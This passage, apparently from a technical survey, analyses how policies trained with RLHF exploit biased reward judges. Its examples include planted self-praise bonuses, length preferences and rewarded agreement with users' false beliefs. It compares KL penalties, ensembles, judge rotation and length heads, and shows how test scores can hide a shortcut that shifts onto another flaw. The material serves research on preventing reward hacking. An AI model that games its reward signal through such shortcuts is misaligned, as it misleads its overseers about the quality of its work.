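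If the judge adds 0.1 to the score for every 100 tokens, a length penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens cancels the bias exactly. But if the judge's bonus levels off after 500 tokens, the penalty keeps growing, and answers longer than that score too low. The penalty has to match the shape of the bias as well as its size.

A length head should behave similarly. Lamparth and colleagues prove why in a simplified setting, where they describe a reward by its best linear fit on features such as length and confidence. Subtracting the length term makes the reward's coefficient on length zero and leaves all the other coefficients unchanged. In this idealized setting, the full bonus for self-praise stays in the quality head.

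ODIN removes the reward's correlation with length. A closing line of self-praise does make a response longer, but only by 20 tokens, which is small compared with ordinary differences in length. Suppose that lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens and one response in ten ends in self-praise. Removing the part of the bonus that correlates with length then leaves more than 99% of the bonus in place. A length head can also remove too much, leaving the quality head less able to recognize when longer answers are better because they contain more.

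### Five judges, one of them biased

If five judges agree on the clean reward and only one gives the bonus, averaging their scores reduces the bonus to 0.1. With β at 0.1, the odds of self-praise then grow by a factor of 2.7 instead of 148, and its final rate is 2.7%. Averaging limits self-praise as much as making the KL penalty five times stronger would, but without restraining genuine improvement. The final rate rises to 7% if two judges share the bias, 17% if three do, and 36% if four do, and it returns to 60% if all five do.

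If the judges otherwise agree, taking the minimum of the five scores removes the bonus entirely as long as at least one judge is unbiased. Real judges also differ at random, so a small part of the bonus can remain. Without the bonus, the biased judge would give the lowest score about one time in five. In those cases the bonus raises the minimum, but only as far as the next lowest score. With independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum rises by at most 0.13 standard deviations on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, self-praise raises the final score by about 0.013 instead of 0.5.

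If the reward is the judges' mean score minus the standard deviation, one biased judge out of five turns the bonus into a penalty. The bias raises the mean by 0.1 but the standard deviation by 0.2, so self-praise lowers the reward by 0.1. If all five judges share the bias, the standard deviation doesn't rise and the policy keeps the full 0.5 bonus.

These cautious rules are weaker against the opposite mistake. Suppose one judge unfairly takes 0.5 off every answer that contains a numbered list. The average lowers the score by only 0.1, but the minimum lowers it by the full 0.5, which with β at 0.1 cuts the odds of a numbered list by a factor of 148. A test could reveal this weakness by planting a deduction, but not by planting a bonus.

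Judge rotation uses the score of one randomly drawn judge instead of the average over all the judges. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse the same choice in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they train models to recommend films, books and music in response to Reddit requests that several people have answered with different titles. A generated list can be scored by counting its matches with one reply drawn at random, or by averaging the matches over all the replies. They prove that both methods give the same expected update, provided the scale of the advantages is fixed, and that averaging never has the higher variance. With judges in place of replies, rotation is a noisier version of the ensemble that needs one judge call per response instead of five. Like the ensemble, it gives self-praise an average bonus of 0.1.

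That holds only if the judge changes faster than the policy learns. If each judge stayed in place long enough for training to settle, self-praise would climb to 60% under the biased judge and fall to 1% under the others. It would average about 13% over a full cycle, compared with 2.7% for fast switching. The final model would also depend on which judge came last.

### Small bonuses under group normalization

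Suppose that all eight responses in a GRPO group have the same clean reward and one of them praises itself. The bonus is then the only difference between them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its size:

$$A = \frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 2.47$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. A bonus of 0.5 gives this advantage, and so does a bonus of 0.1. (The figure assumes the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. The version that divides by eight gives 2.65.) Li and colleagues derive the same number for any response that leads seven tied ones, however small its lead.

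Averaging five judges therefore gives no protection in a tied group, but rotating them does. In four draws out of five, an unbiased judge scores all the responses equally, so every advantage is zero. In the fifth, the biased judge scores the group and self-praise gets an advantage of 2.47, which averages to 0.49 over the five draws.

Ties are an extreme case, so the table below also includes a group whose clean rewards run from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In this group, self-praise adds 0.5 to the reward of the response that contains it. The table shows that response's advantage.

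| Clean rewards in the group | No bias | Biased judge alone | Mean of five judges | Rotation, averaged over draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0.49 |
| Spread from 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.20 | 1.34 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the spread-out group, averaging and rotation are nearly equivalent, and both remove most of the effect. The size of the bonus matters there because differences in quality account for most of the standard deviation. Averaging becomes less useful as those differences shrink, which may happen late in training, when the policy gives similar answers to the same prompt.

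Exact ties should be common when a rubric has only a few yes-or-no criteria, and rare in an average of five finely graded scores. But averaging also reduces the judges' random errors. Suppose the responses are equally good and each judge's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The biased judge's bonus is ten times that error. Averaging five judges cuts the bonus by a factor of 5 but the error by only $\sqrt{5}$, so the bonus is still about 4.5 times the remaining error. After normalization, the self-praising response would stand out almost as clearly as before. The minimum works much better here because it removes nearly all of the bonus before the division.

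Several researchers have studied this amplification without planting a bias. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division can turn tiny reward differences into advantages of around one. It reports better results without the division when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this bound rises as reward variance falls.

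Li and colleagues may have seen this amplification in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on averaged rewards with group normalization. Training went well at first, but after about 850 steps the model's KL divergence from the starting model had jumped from 0.6 to 47. When they added a control on list length and trained another model on the averaged reward, training was normal and the results were about as good as with their preferred method. They therefore call the amplification a worst case, not a typical outcome.

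To avoid this problem, they also tested normalizing the rewards from each reply separately and then averaging the advantages. Applied to judges, this would give self-praise 0.49 in the tied group, the same as rotation but without a random draw, though it needs all five judge calls.

Other remedies weaken in the same way. A cap at 1 reduces the bonus to 0.1 for answers worth 0.9, but if all eight answers are worth 0.9, the one with self-praise still gets an advantage of 2.47. A length penalty that takes 0.02 off the bonus makes no difference when the answers are otherwise tied and equally long.

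GRPO also changes the KL penalty. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) find that the policy GRPO settles on does not follow the exponential formula given earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation σ effectively replaces β with βσ, so the penalty weakens as the policy's rewards become more uniform. GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence also has a different gradient from the divergence itself. For a question with two possible answers and a large group, their solution depends on β and the starting rate but not on how much better one answer scores.

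If answers with and without self-praise have equal clean rewards, and self-praise starts at 1%, Vojnovic and Yun's formula predicts that it rises to 99% when β is 0.1, 94% when β is 0.25 and 80% when β is 0.5. The exponential formula gave 60%, 7% and 2.7%. This two-answer case is too pessimistic because real clean rewards vary, but it suggests that a KL penalty under GRPO may be far weaker than its β implies. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO recovers the standard objective if it stops dividing by the standard deviation of rewards and also corrects its KL estimate.

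Even without the division, a shortcut gets the largest advantage where honest answers seldom succeed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems against judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. Exploits took hold only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses there, so an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Without the division, the advantage would have been about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

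In the same experiments, Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which an exploit took hold was close to inversely proportional to the number of rewarded examples per step at the start. If that carries over, using one biased judge in a rotation of five should delay a shortcut's onset about fivefold, for example from step 100 to around step 500. A 300-step test would end before then, and the mitigation would appear completely successful. The delay could be longer, or permanent, if the other four judges penalize the shortcut instead of ignoring it.

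### Predictions by remedy and type of bias

The table lists predictions for a feature that starts at 1%, with a β of 0.1 unless stated otherwise. Percentages are final rates of self-praise with rewards on their original scale. For ensembles and rotation, the first column of predictions assumes that one judge in five is biased. The length bias adds 0.1 per 100 tokens to the reward from the single judge or from one of the five.

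| Remedy | Self-praise, bonus 0.5 | Self-praise, bias shared by all judges | Preference for length | Effect of group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60% | 60% | Slows growth in length | Weakens the penalty, most of all when rewards are similar |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.7%, with smaller genuine gains | 2.7% | Slows it more | Same |
| Cap at 1 | 9% on the easier task, 60% on the harder one | Same | Stops paying for length once the score reaches 1 | No protection in tied groups below the cap |
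| Length penalty, 0.1 per 100 tokens | 55% | 55% | Cancels it | Little change if lengths vary |
| Length head | About 60% | About 60% | Removes it, with some of the value of useful detail | Leaves the self-praise bonus fully exposed |
| Mean of five judges | 2.7% | 60% | Reduces it to a fifth | No protection in tied groups |
| Minimum of five judges | About 1% | 60% | Removes nearly all of it | Protection mostly survives |
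| Rotation among five judges | 2.7% if switching is fast | 60% | Reduces it to a fifth on average | A fifth of the full push in tied groups |

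## Why a reward model's test scores cannot show whether a bias was removed or displaced

A judge usually has more than one flaw. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, agreement with the user and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases involving the order of answers and the style of particular models. When a remedy stops a policy from gaining reward through one flaw, optimization pressure may lead it to exploit another. This *displacement*, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, appears in the policy's responses, so tests of the reward model alone can miss it.

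### Two shortcuts that compete for the last line

Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to a response's score if its last line is self-praise (shortcut A) and 0.4 if its last line is an offer of further help (shortcut B). The starting model uses each shortcut in 1% of its responses, and never both in the same response, since there is only one last line. As in the earlier calculations, neither shortcut is related to quality, β is 0.1, and training continues to the optimum.

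The exponential formula multiplies each starting share by $e^{\text{bonus}/\beta}$. That gives a weight of $0.01 \times e^5 \approx 1.48$ for A, $0.01 \times e^4 \approx 0.55$ for B and 0.98 for responses with neither. Dividing by the total of 3.01, A settles at 49% of responses and B at 18%. Removing A's bonus returns its weight to 0.01 and shrinks the total to 1.54. B then rises to 36%, although its bonus is unchanged, because some responses that would have ended with A now end with B.

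The result depends on how often the starting model combines the two shortcuts. If it can use both in the same response and uses each independently of the other, B does not change. If half of the responses with one shortcut also contain the other, B falls sharply.

| A and B in the starting model | B with both bonuses | B after deleting A's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 18% | 36% |
| Independent | 36% | 36% |
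| Together half the time | 96% | 36% |

B ends at 36% in every row, so we can't tell from the final policy alone whether any pressure moved. We also need the policy trained with both bonuses. Tests of the judge don't help either, because in all three rows its bonuses are 0.5 and 0.4 before the correction and 0 and 0.4 after it.

The first two rows are hard to tell apart before training. The starting model writes both shortcuts in one response out of 10,000 if they are independent and never if they are exclusive, so a sample of 3,000 responses would probably contain no response with both in either case.

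In the last row, A also remains in 18% of responses after its bonus is removed, because it often accompanies B. So a correction can completely remove the judge's bias towards A and still leave A far above its starting rate.

A correction can still help when it displaces a bias. When the shortcuts exclude each other, deleting A's bonus cuts the share of responses with either shortcut from 67% to 36%. Suppose both shortcuts do some damage, and the bonuses above already include the judge's penalty for it. The correction then makes the average response worse only if B is at least 2.8 times as damaging as A. Displacement is therefore more worrying when the correction removes a mild flaw and leaves a serious one.

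Lamparth and colleagues derive a general formula for features that follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. If the judge pays $a$ per unit of the first feature, removing that payment shifts the average of the second by

$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's responses. A negative correlation means that the second feature rises. The formula fits the direction of the changes in the table, but not their size. The correlation between the exclusive closing lines is only −0.01 in the starting model, yet B gains 17 percentage points. Training makes both lines common, and by then their correlation is −0.46.

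Real features show such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. By the formula, removing a reward for length should make such endorsements more common. However, the same models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the writer had no reliable association with length, so the correlation depends on how one measures sycophancy.

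### Measuring a bias and subtracting it

The theory starts with *features*, measurable surface properties of a response such as its length or expressed confidence. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about true reward once we know the prompt and the other listed features. True reward is the quality training is supposed to improve.

The *linear reliance* of a judge on these features is the set of coefficients in the best linear fit to its scores:

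$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of feature values, $r$ is the judge's score, and the averages run over a fixed test set. The fit includes all the features at once, so the coefficient on length doesn't absorb an effect that really belongs to confidence.

A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The basic version subtracts the feature's contribution:

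$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the targeted feature and $g_i$ its coefficient. As noted for length heads, this makes the target's coefficient zero on the test set and leaves the others unchanged.

A length penalty has this form, except that an experimenter chooses the coefficient instead of estimating it. A length head serves the same purpose inside the reward model. An ensemble fits the broader definition because averaging a biased judge with unbiased ones reduces reliance on that judge's bias, though an ensemble doesn't target any specific bias. A KL penalty doesn't fit because it doesn't change the reward.

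Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that earlier methods of correcting length bias either ignore its shape or assume it is linear. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) criticizes methods that handle a single type of bias or only simple linear correlations. More flexible methods can describe a bias better, but they still estimate it from one set of responses, and the policy may later write quite different ones.

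### The test set and the policy's own responses

A judge can appear to favour length even if it never scores the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. Suppose a test set contains an easy prompt whose answers have 100 to 200 tokens and all score 0.3, and a hard prompt whose answers have 500 to 600 tokens and all score 0.7. In a linear fit with an intercept across the whole set, scores rise by about 0.1 per 100 tokens. Subtracting this trend removes the overall relation between length and score, but the shortest answer to each prompt now scores highest. Because training compares answers to the same prompt, the corrected scores reward the policy for writing shorter answers.

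Lamparth and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining a version of linear reliance that measures everything relative to each prompt's average. This matters in practice, since they found a similar mismatch in best-of-N tests of a published length correction.

The problem remains even within a single prompt if the judge's preference isn't linear. If the bonus for length levels off, for example, a correction estimated on shorter answers will penalize length once the policy writes longer ones. Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem a measurement-versus-optimization gap. Researchers estimate the bias on the test set and check the correction on the same kind of data, where the target's coefficient is zero by construction. But the policy is trained on the corrected reward for its own outputs, which keep changing during training.

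### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average value of any other spurious feature changed.

| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature moved | Another spurious feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
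| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the gain from removing the first bias outweighs any harm from the second, so an overall quality score does not reveal the second bias. Overcorrection can happen because the correction subtracts too much, in which case a weaker correction would fix it, or because the feature carried real information, as length often does.

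The table counts changes in either direction. If two biases tend to occur together and removing one also reduces the other, the result still goes in the right-hand column, even though most people would welcome it. Readers therefore need the direction of the change as well as the label to tell whether pressure moved onto another flaw.

The outcome can also depend on the test set used to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues show this in a simulation where a judge favours both unusually long and unusually short responses. On a test set of typical responses, they estimated a length-bias coefficient of 1.0. Subtracting this bias led to harmful substitution, and true reward fell by 0.10. On a test set centred 1.5 standard deviations below the typical length, the coefficient was −1.4, so the correction added reward for length. True reward then rose by 0.14, a contaminated success. The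 judge, starting model and β were the same in both cases.

The simulations used 100,000 preference samples for each of 50 random seeds and always produced the predicted outcome. This confirms the algebra, but it is little evidence of how often language models behave this way, because the simulated responses follow the theory's assumptions.

Human preference data vary by source, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Arduin Findeis and colleagues about a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones. Where the rule applied, it agreed with 58% of human choices in one dataset and 41% in another. A correction would therefore treat neutrality as something people like if it were estimated from the first dataset, but as something they dislike if it were estimated from the second.

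### Four starting models with identical test scores

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every test response. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, style-controlled accuracy, correlation with true reward, linear reliance and any combination of these. Popular reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench report scores of this kind.

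The proof constructs four situations that give the same test results but different outcomes. Each response has three features, called length, confidence and quality. The judge's score is the sum of all three, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction subtracts length from the judge's score. The features are uncorrelated on the test set. All four situations have the same test set, judge, correction and β, and differ only in how strongly length correlates with confidence and quality in the starting model's responses.

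If the features are normally distributed, each feature's average after training equals its weight in the judge's score, plus the weight of every other feature multiplied by that feature's correlation with it, all divided by β. The table lists these averages for β = 1, in standard deviations from the starting average.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, before and after correction | Quality, before and after correction | Outcome |
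|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, long responses from the starting model tend to be poor, so rewarding length lowers quality and removing that reward helps. In the last row, long responses tend to be good, and the same correction lowers quality. Test set results can't be used to distinguish these cases because the test set doesn't depend on the starting model.

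The harmful substitution row is an odd example of displacement because confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The drop in quality comes from the link between length and quality, not from confidence. The argument doesn't depend on confidence falling, though. If we change the correlation between length and confidence to −0.5, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0 while quality still falls from 1.1 to 1.0. Pressure has then moved onto confidence, and the test scores are still identical.

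The theorem also requires a test set that doesn't come from the starting model. If the test responses are samples from that model and β is known, we can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate what the optimized policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues point this out, but add that the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. For example, when the two closing lines are independent, a sample of 3,000 responses has a 74% chance of containing none with both. With such a sample, the weighted estimate for B before the correction would be about 18% instead of the true 36%, and we would predict a displacement that never happens.

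Test scores can still be useful in general, despite the proof that four such cases exist. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 with best-of-N selection and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. So a reward model with a better score usually trains a better policy, but there are many exceptions. In another experiment they cite, Hamish Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. That reversal could be chance, though, because the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

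### Rankings hide the size of the rewards

Many benchmarks check only whether the judge ranks a good response above a bad one. If a correction halves every reward, the rankings and the scores on these benchmarks stay the same, even though halving the rewards has the same effect on training as doubling β.

Subtracting a bias can even make the rewards more spread out. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the reward for length partly cancels the rewards for the other two features, because long responses tend to score low on both. Removing it raises the standard deviation of the total reward from 1.12 to 1.41, an increase of about 26%. If β is unchanged, the policy may exploit other flaws more for that reason alone.

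Group normalization in GRPO is another way that correcting one bias could strengthen another. Suppose that length contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 to the rewards within a group and everything else independently contributes 0.1. The total standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, is about 0.22. If a correction removes the length term, GRPO divides by 0.1, and the push towards every other rewarded feature more than doubles. B could therefore become more common under GRPO even if it is independent of A, whereas the exponential formula rules out such an increase. The push towards genuine quality grows by the same factor, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

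### Measurements that do separate the outcomes

A second theorem shows that we can always tell the outcomes apart if we know which features are spurious and measure their averages and the true reward under both optimized policies. The proof is short because we define the outcomes by exactly these quantities. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It applies to any remedy that produces a policy, so we could use it to classify a KL penalty or judge rotation, even though neither subtracts a feature from the reward.

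Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two popular comparisons of chat models, evaluate the policy's own responses. They can suggest whether true reward rose, but they don't measure how other spurious features changed.

The required list of spurious features is hard to draw up because preference data can't fully show which features matter, and many matter in part. Under the definition, a shortcut that makes responses worse also counts as relevant, not spurious, because true reward then depends on it. If the definition is read literally, a policy that switched to such a shortcut would count as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues answer that anyone who targets a feature has already declared it spurious. That is reasonable for the targeted feature but doesn't settle whether other features are spurious.

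They also assume that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This assumption fails for two closing lines that can't appear together, and for counts such as the number of exclamation marks, which can only go so high in a short response. The calculation for the closing lines doesn't depend on this assumption, but the formal definition of a spurious feature does.

Averages can also hide changes. A policy might become overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones while its average confidence stays the same. An evaluation also cannot detect changes in features it does not measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept both limits and say that even a broad evaluation can show only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

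Checking more features raises the chance of a false alarm. In real data no average stays exactly the same, so Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as moved only if the change exceeds its margin of error. With ten independent features and the usual 5% error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to move when none has. They accept these false alarms to catch more real displacement. An experiment with few runs has wide margins of error and can also miss a substantial change, so a finding of no drift means little unless the report gives the size of the drift that the experiment could have detected.

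### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation.

| Number of works | Evidence about the resulting policy | Outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | True reward fell in at least one setting | Overcorrection or harmful substitution in that setting |
| 12 | A measure of true reward rose, but the work didn't track a stated list of other spurious features | Successful mitigation, contaminated success or harmful substitution |
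| 13 | No separate measurement of the correction's effect on true reward | Any |

Harmful substitution remains possible for the twelve because their measures of quality are imperfect and may miss the damage. This group includes *ODIN*, the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, and both methods described earlier that were tested on phrases planted in preference data. It also includes the correction by Zhao and colleagues, which improved the length-controlled win rate in all seven settings they reported. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* is among the thirteen. The method of Fein and colleagues, several of whom also conducted the survey, is among the five because true reward fell for one of five reward models in a re-test.

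Several of the twelve recorded the length of the policy's responses, but most of these were meant to correct a length bias. One also recorded refusals. None of the 30 measured how much confidence the policy's responses expressed, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty.

The survey sets a standard that its authors had only just proposed, so it isn't surprising that earlier work doesn't meet it. Most of these methods may well do more good than harm, but the published evidence doesn't show that any of them removed a bias without another taking its place.

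### What a planted bias makes easier

Lamparth and colleagues don't discuss biases planted in a judge, but planting one removes some of these difficulties. Experimenters know what the bias targets, how large a bonus it adds, and that the bonus carries no information about quality. Subtracting the exact bonus recovers the clean reward, so a control policy trained on the clean reward shows what a perfect correction would achieve.

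This control also helps to interpret displacement. Suppose A is the planted shortcut and B is a natural flaw of the judge, with B at 18% in the biased run and 36% after training on the clean reward. A remedy that also leaves B at 36% counts as substitution in the outcome table, even though it has done no worse than perfect removal of A would. If B reached 50%, the extra 14 points would be a side effect of the remedy.

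The clean reward is less helpful for judging whether the responses improved. Since B is a natural flaw, its bonus of 0.4 is part of the clean reward. When B rises from 18% to 36%, the average clean reward goes up by 0.07 even though the responses are no better, so displacement looks like progress. A gold judge that doesn't share the flaw would avoid this mistake. Planting B as well would also avoid it, because the clean reward would then exclude both bonuses and the experimenters could track both shortcuts.

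Planting a bias doesn't reveal all of the judge's other flaws, or changes that don't affect the averages. The result also depends on the starting model. A mitigation that doesn't shift pressure to another bias in one model may do so in another model that combines the same two habits slightly less often.

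## Experiments with one judge

Four of the six remedies keep a single judge: the KL penalty, the reward cap, the length penalty and the length head. Researchers have tested only the KL penalty against anything close to a planted bonus, and the other three mainly against the natural bias towards long answers. Length resembles a planted feature because a program can count tokens exactly, so we can see how much the behaviour changed. The size of the bias is less certain, since longer answers are sometimes better and deserve part of their extra reward. These experiments also lack a clean reward, so researchers have to measure quality with a stronger model or human raters.

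### A planted preference for agreement

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in a judge by instructing it to give a response one point for reinforcing the user's stated belief, even a false one, and nothing for politely correcting it. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, answered trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so the researchers could read both probabilities from the model and calculate the optimum of the KL-penalized objective exactly, without training any weights.

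Before optimization, 3.1% of the answers were wrong. The table shows the percentage at the optimum for two sizes of judge.

| KL weight β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, 27B judge | 6.4% | 12.6% | 37.7% | 89.5% |
| Wrong answers, 9B judge | 6.9% | 14.5% | 45.0% | 92.0% |
| Formula with a uniform bonus of 0.75 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 39.0% | 92.8% |

The last row applies the earlier exponential formula with the same bonus for every question. It closely matches the figures measured for the 27B judge, but those come from the same formula, so the agreement shows only that the judge's bonus was fairly uniform across questions. The bonus was smaller than the one point specified in the instructions, so anyone who plants a bias through a prompt should measure its size.

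The error rate doubled even under the strongest penalty, which would also have slowed useful learning. If the judge had instead taken one point off wrong answers, a β of 0.25 would have cut errors from 3.1% to 0.06%, but a β of 1 would have cut them only to 1.2%.

The planted bias was also narrower than its instructions, which also covered users who deny a correct answer. When users did this, the share of wrong answers went from 4.3% before optimization against the 27B judge to 3.4% after it.

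### The peak in true quality

In a real training run, a KL penalty also affects how far the policy has moved when training stops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a gold judge, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that labelled all their preference data. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

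$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where its slope is zero. The gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If the curve holds that far, a policy that peaks at 10 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms) returns to its starting quality at about 74 nats.

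Gao and colleagues then varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold score as runs without a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as stopping the run early would. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

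The finding fits the calculation for a planted bonus, where the penalty restrains skills and shortcuts alike. It also means that a test of a KL penalty needs an unpenalized control at the same distance from the starting model. In a comparison at the same training step, a benefit that early stopping alone would provide could look like an effect of the penalty.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They optimized by best-of-N selection or by reweighting the policy's distribution. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

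$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. On this account, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The theory assumes that labels reflect true quality apart from random noise. A planted bias, or a habit that all the raters share, would tilt the labels in one direction, and more data would only teach it to the reward model more accurately.

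*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a low KL divergence gives no protection when the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose one response in a million gets an undeserved reward of 1,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand gains about one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the undeserved reward is a thousand times larger and such responses are a million times rarer, the same gain requires only about 0.00001 nats. The policy can therefore get a very high reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and performing no better.

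In theory, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. The falling gold scores in the earlier experiments suggest that real errors aren't both light-tailed and independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

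A planted bonus of fixed size can't cause this kind of failure. A policy that starts out using the shortcut in 1% of its responses has to use it in 51% to gain 0.25 in average reward from a bonus of 0.5. That requires a KL divergence of about 1.7 nats from the starting policy. Tests with a fixed bonus are therefore relatively easy for KL penalties.

### ODIN's two heads

The most detailed test of a length head is still *ODIN*, although it dates from 2024 and used Vicuna-7B, a chat model several generations old. Its reward model turns the prompt and response into one internal representation, from which two linear layers compute a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training combines three losses. The usual preference loss applies to the sum of the two scores. A length loss acts on their correlations with the number of tokens, $L$:

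$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. Minimizing this loss pushes the length score towards perfect correlation with length and the quality score towards zero correlation with it. The remaining loss, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the weights of the two layers towards a right angle, so that the layers use different directions in the shared representation. The researchers normalize the weights because the model could otherwise satisfy part of these losses by shrinking the quality layer to zero. The policy then trains on $r^Q$ alone.

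On held-out data, the length head reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) from 0.42 to 0.01, so by this measure it removed the bias. Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Splitting the accuracy by length gives a less reassuring picture:

| Share of pairs judged correctly | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
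| Raters preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs. We can work out from these figures that the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and the quality head about 73%, both more often than the raters.

A likely reason is the mismatch described earlier. The length loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while policy training compares responses to the same prompt, so much of the bias that matters in policy training may have survived.

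### Score against length

To test the policies, GPT-4 compared their responses to 300 prompts with Vicuna's own. The *win score* is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so 50 means no better or worse than the starting model. GPT-4 has its own preference for long answers. *ODIN* therefore plots the win score against average length and compares the best score that each method reaches at each length. A remedy counts as an improvement if it raises this curve, and not merely if it moves the policy along it.

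The researchers ran a large sweep with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on, and a smaller one with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The table gives the PPO settings.

| Remedy | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Larger values limited length but lowered the win score |
| Reward clipped to ±c | 2, 4, no clipping | Some values raised the curve near the starting length |
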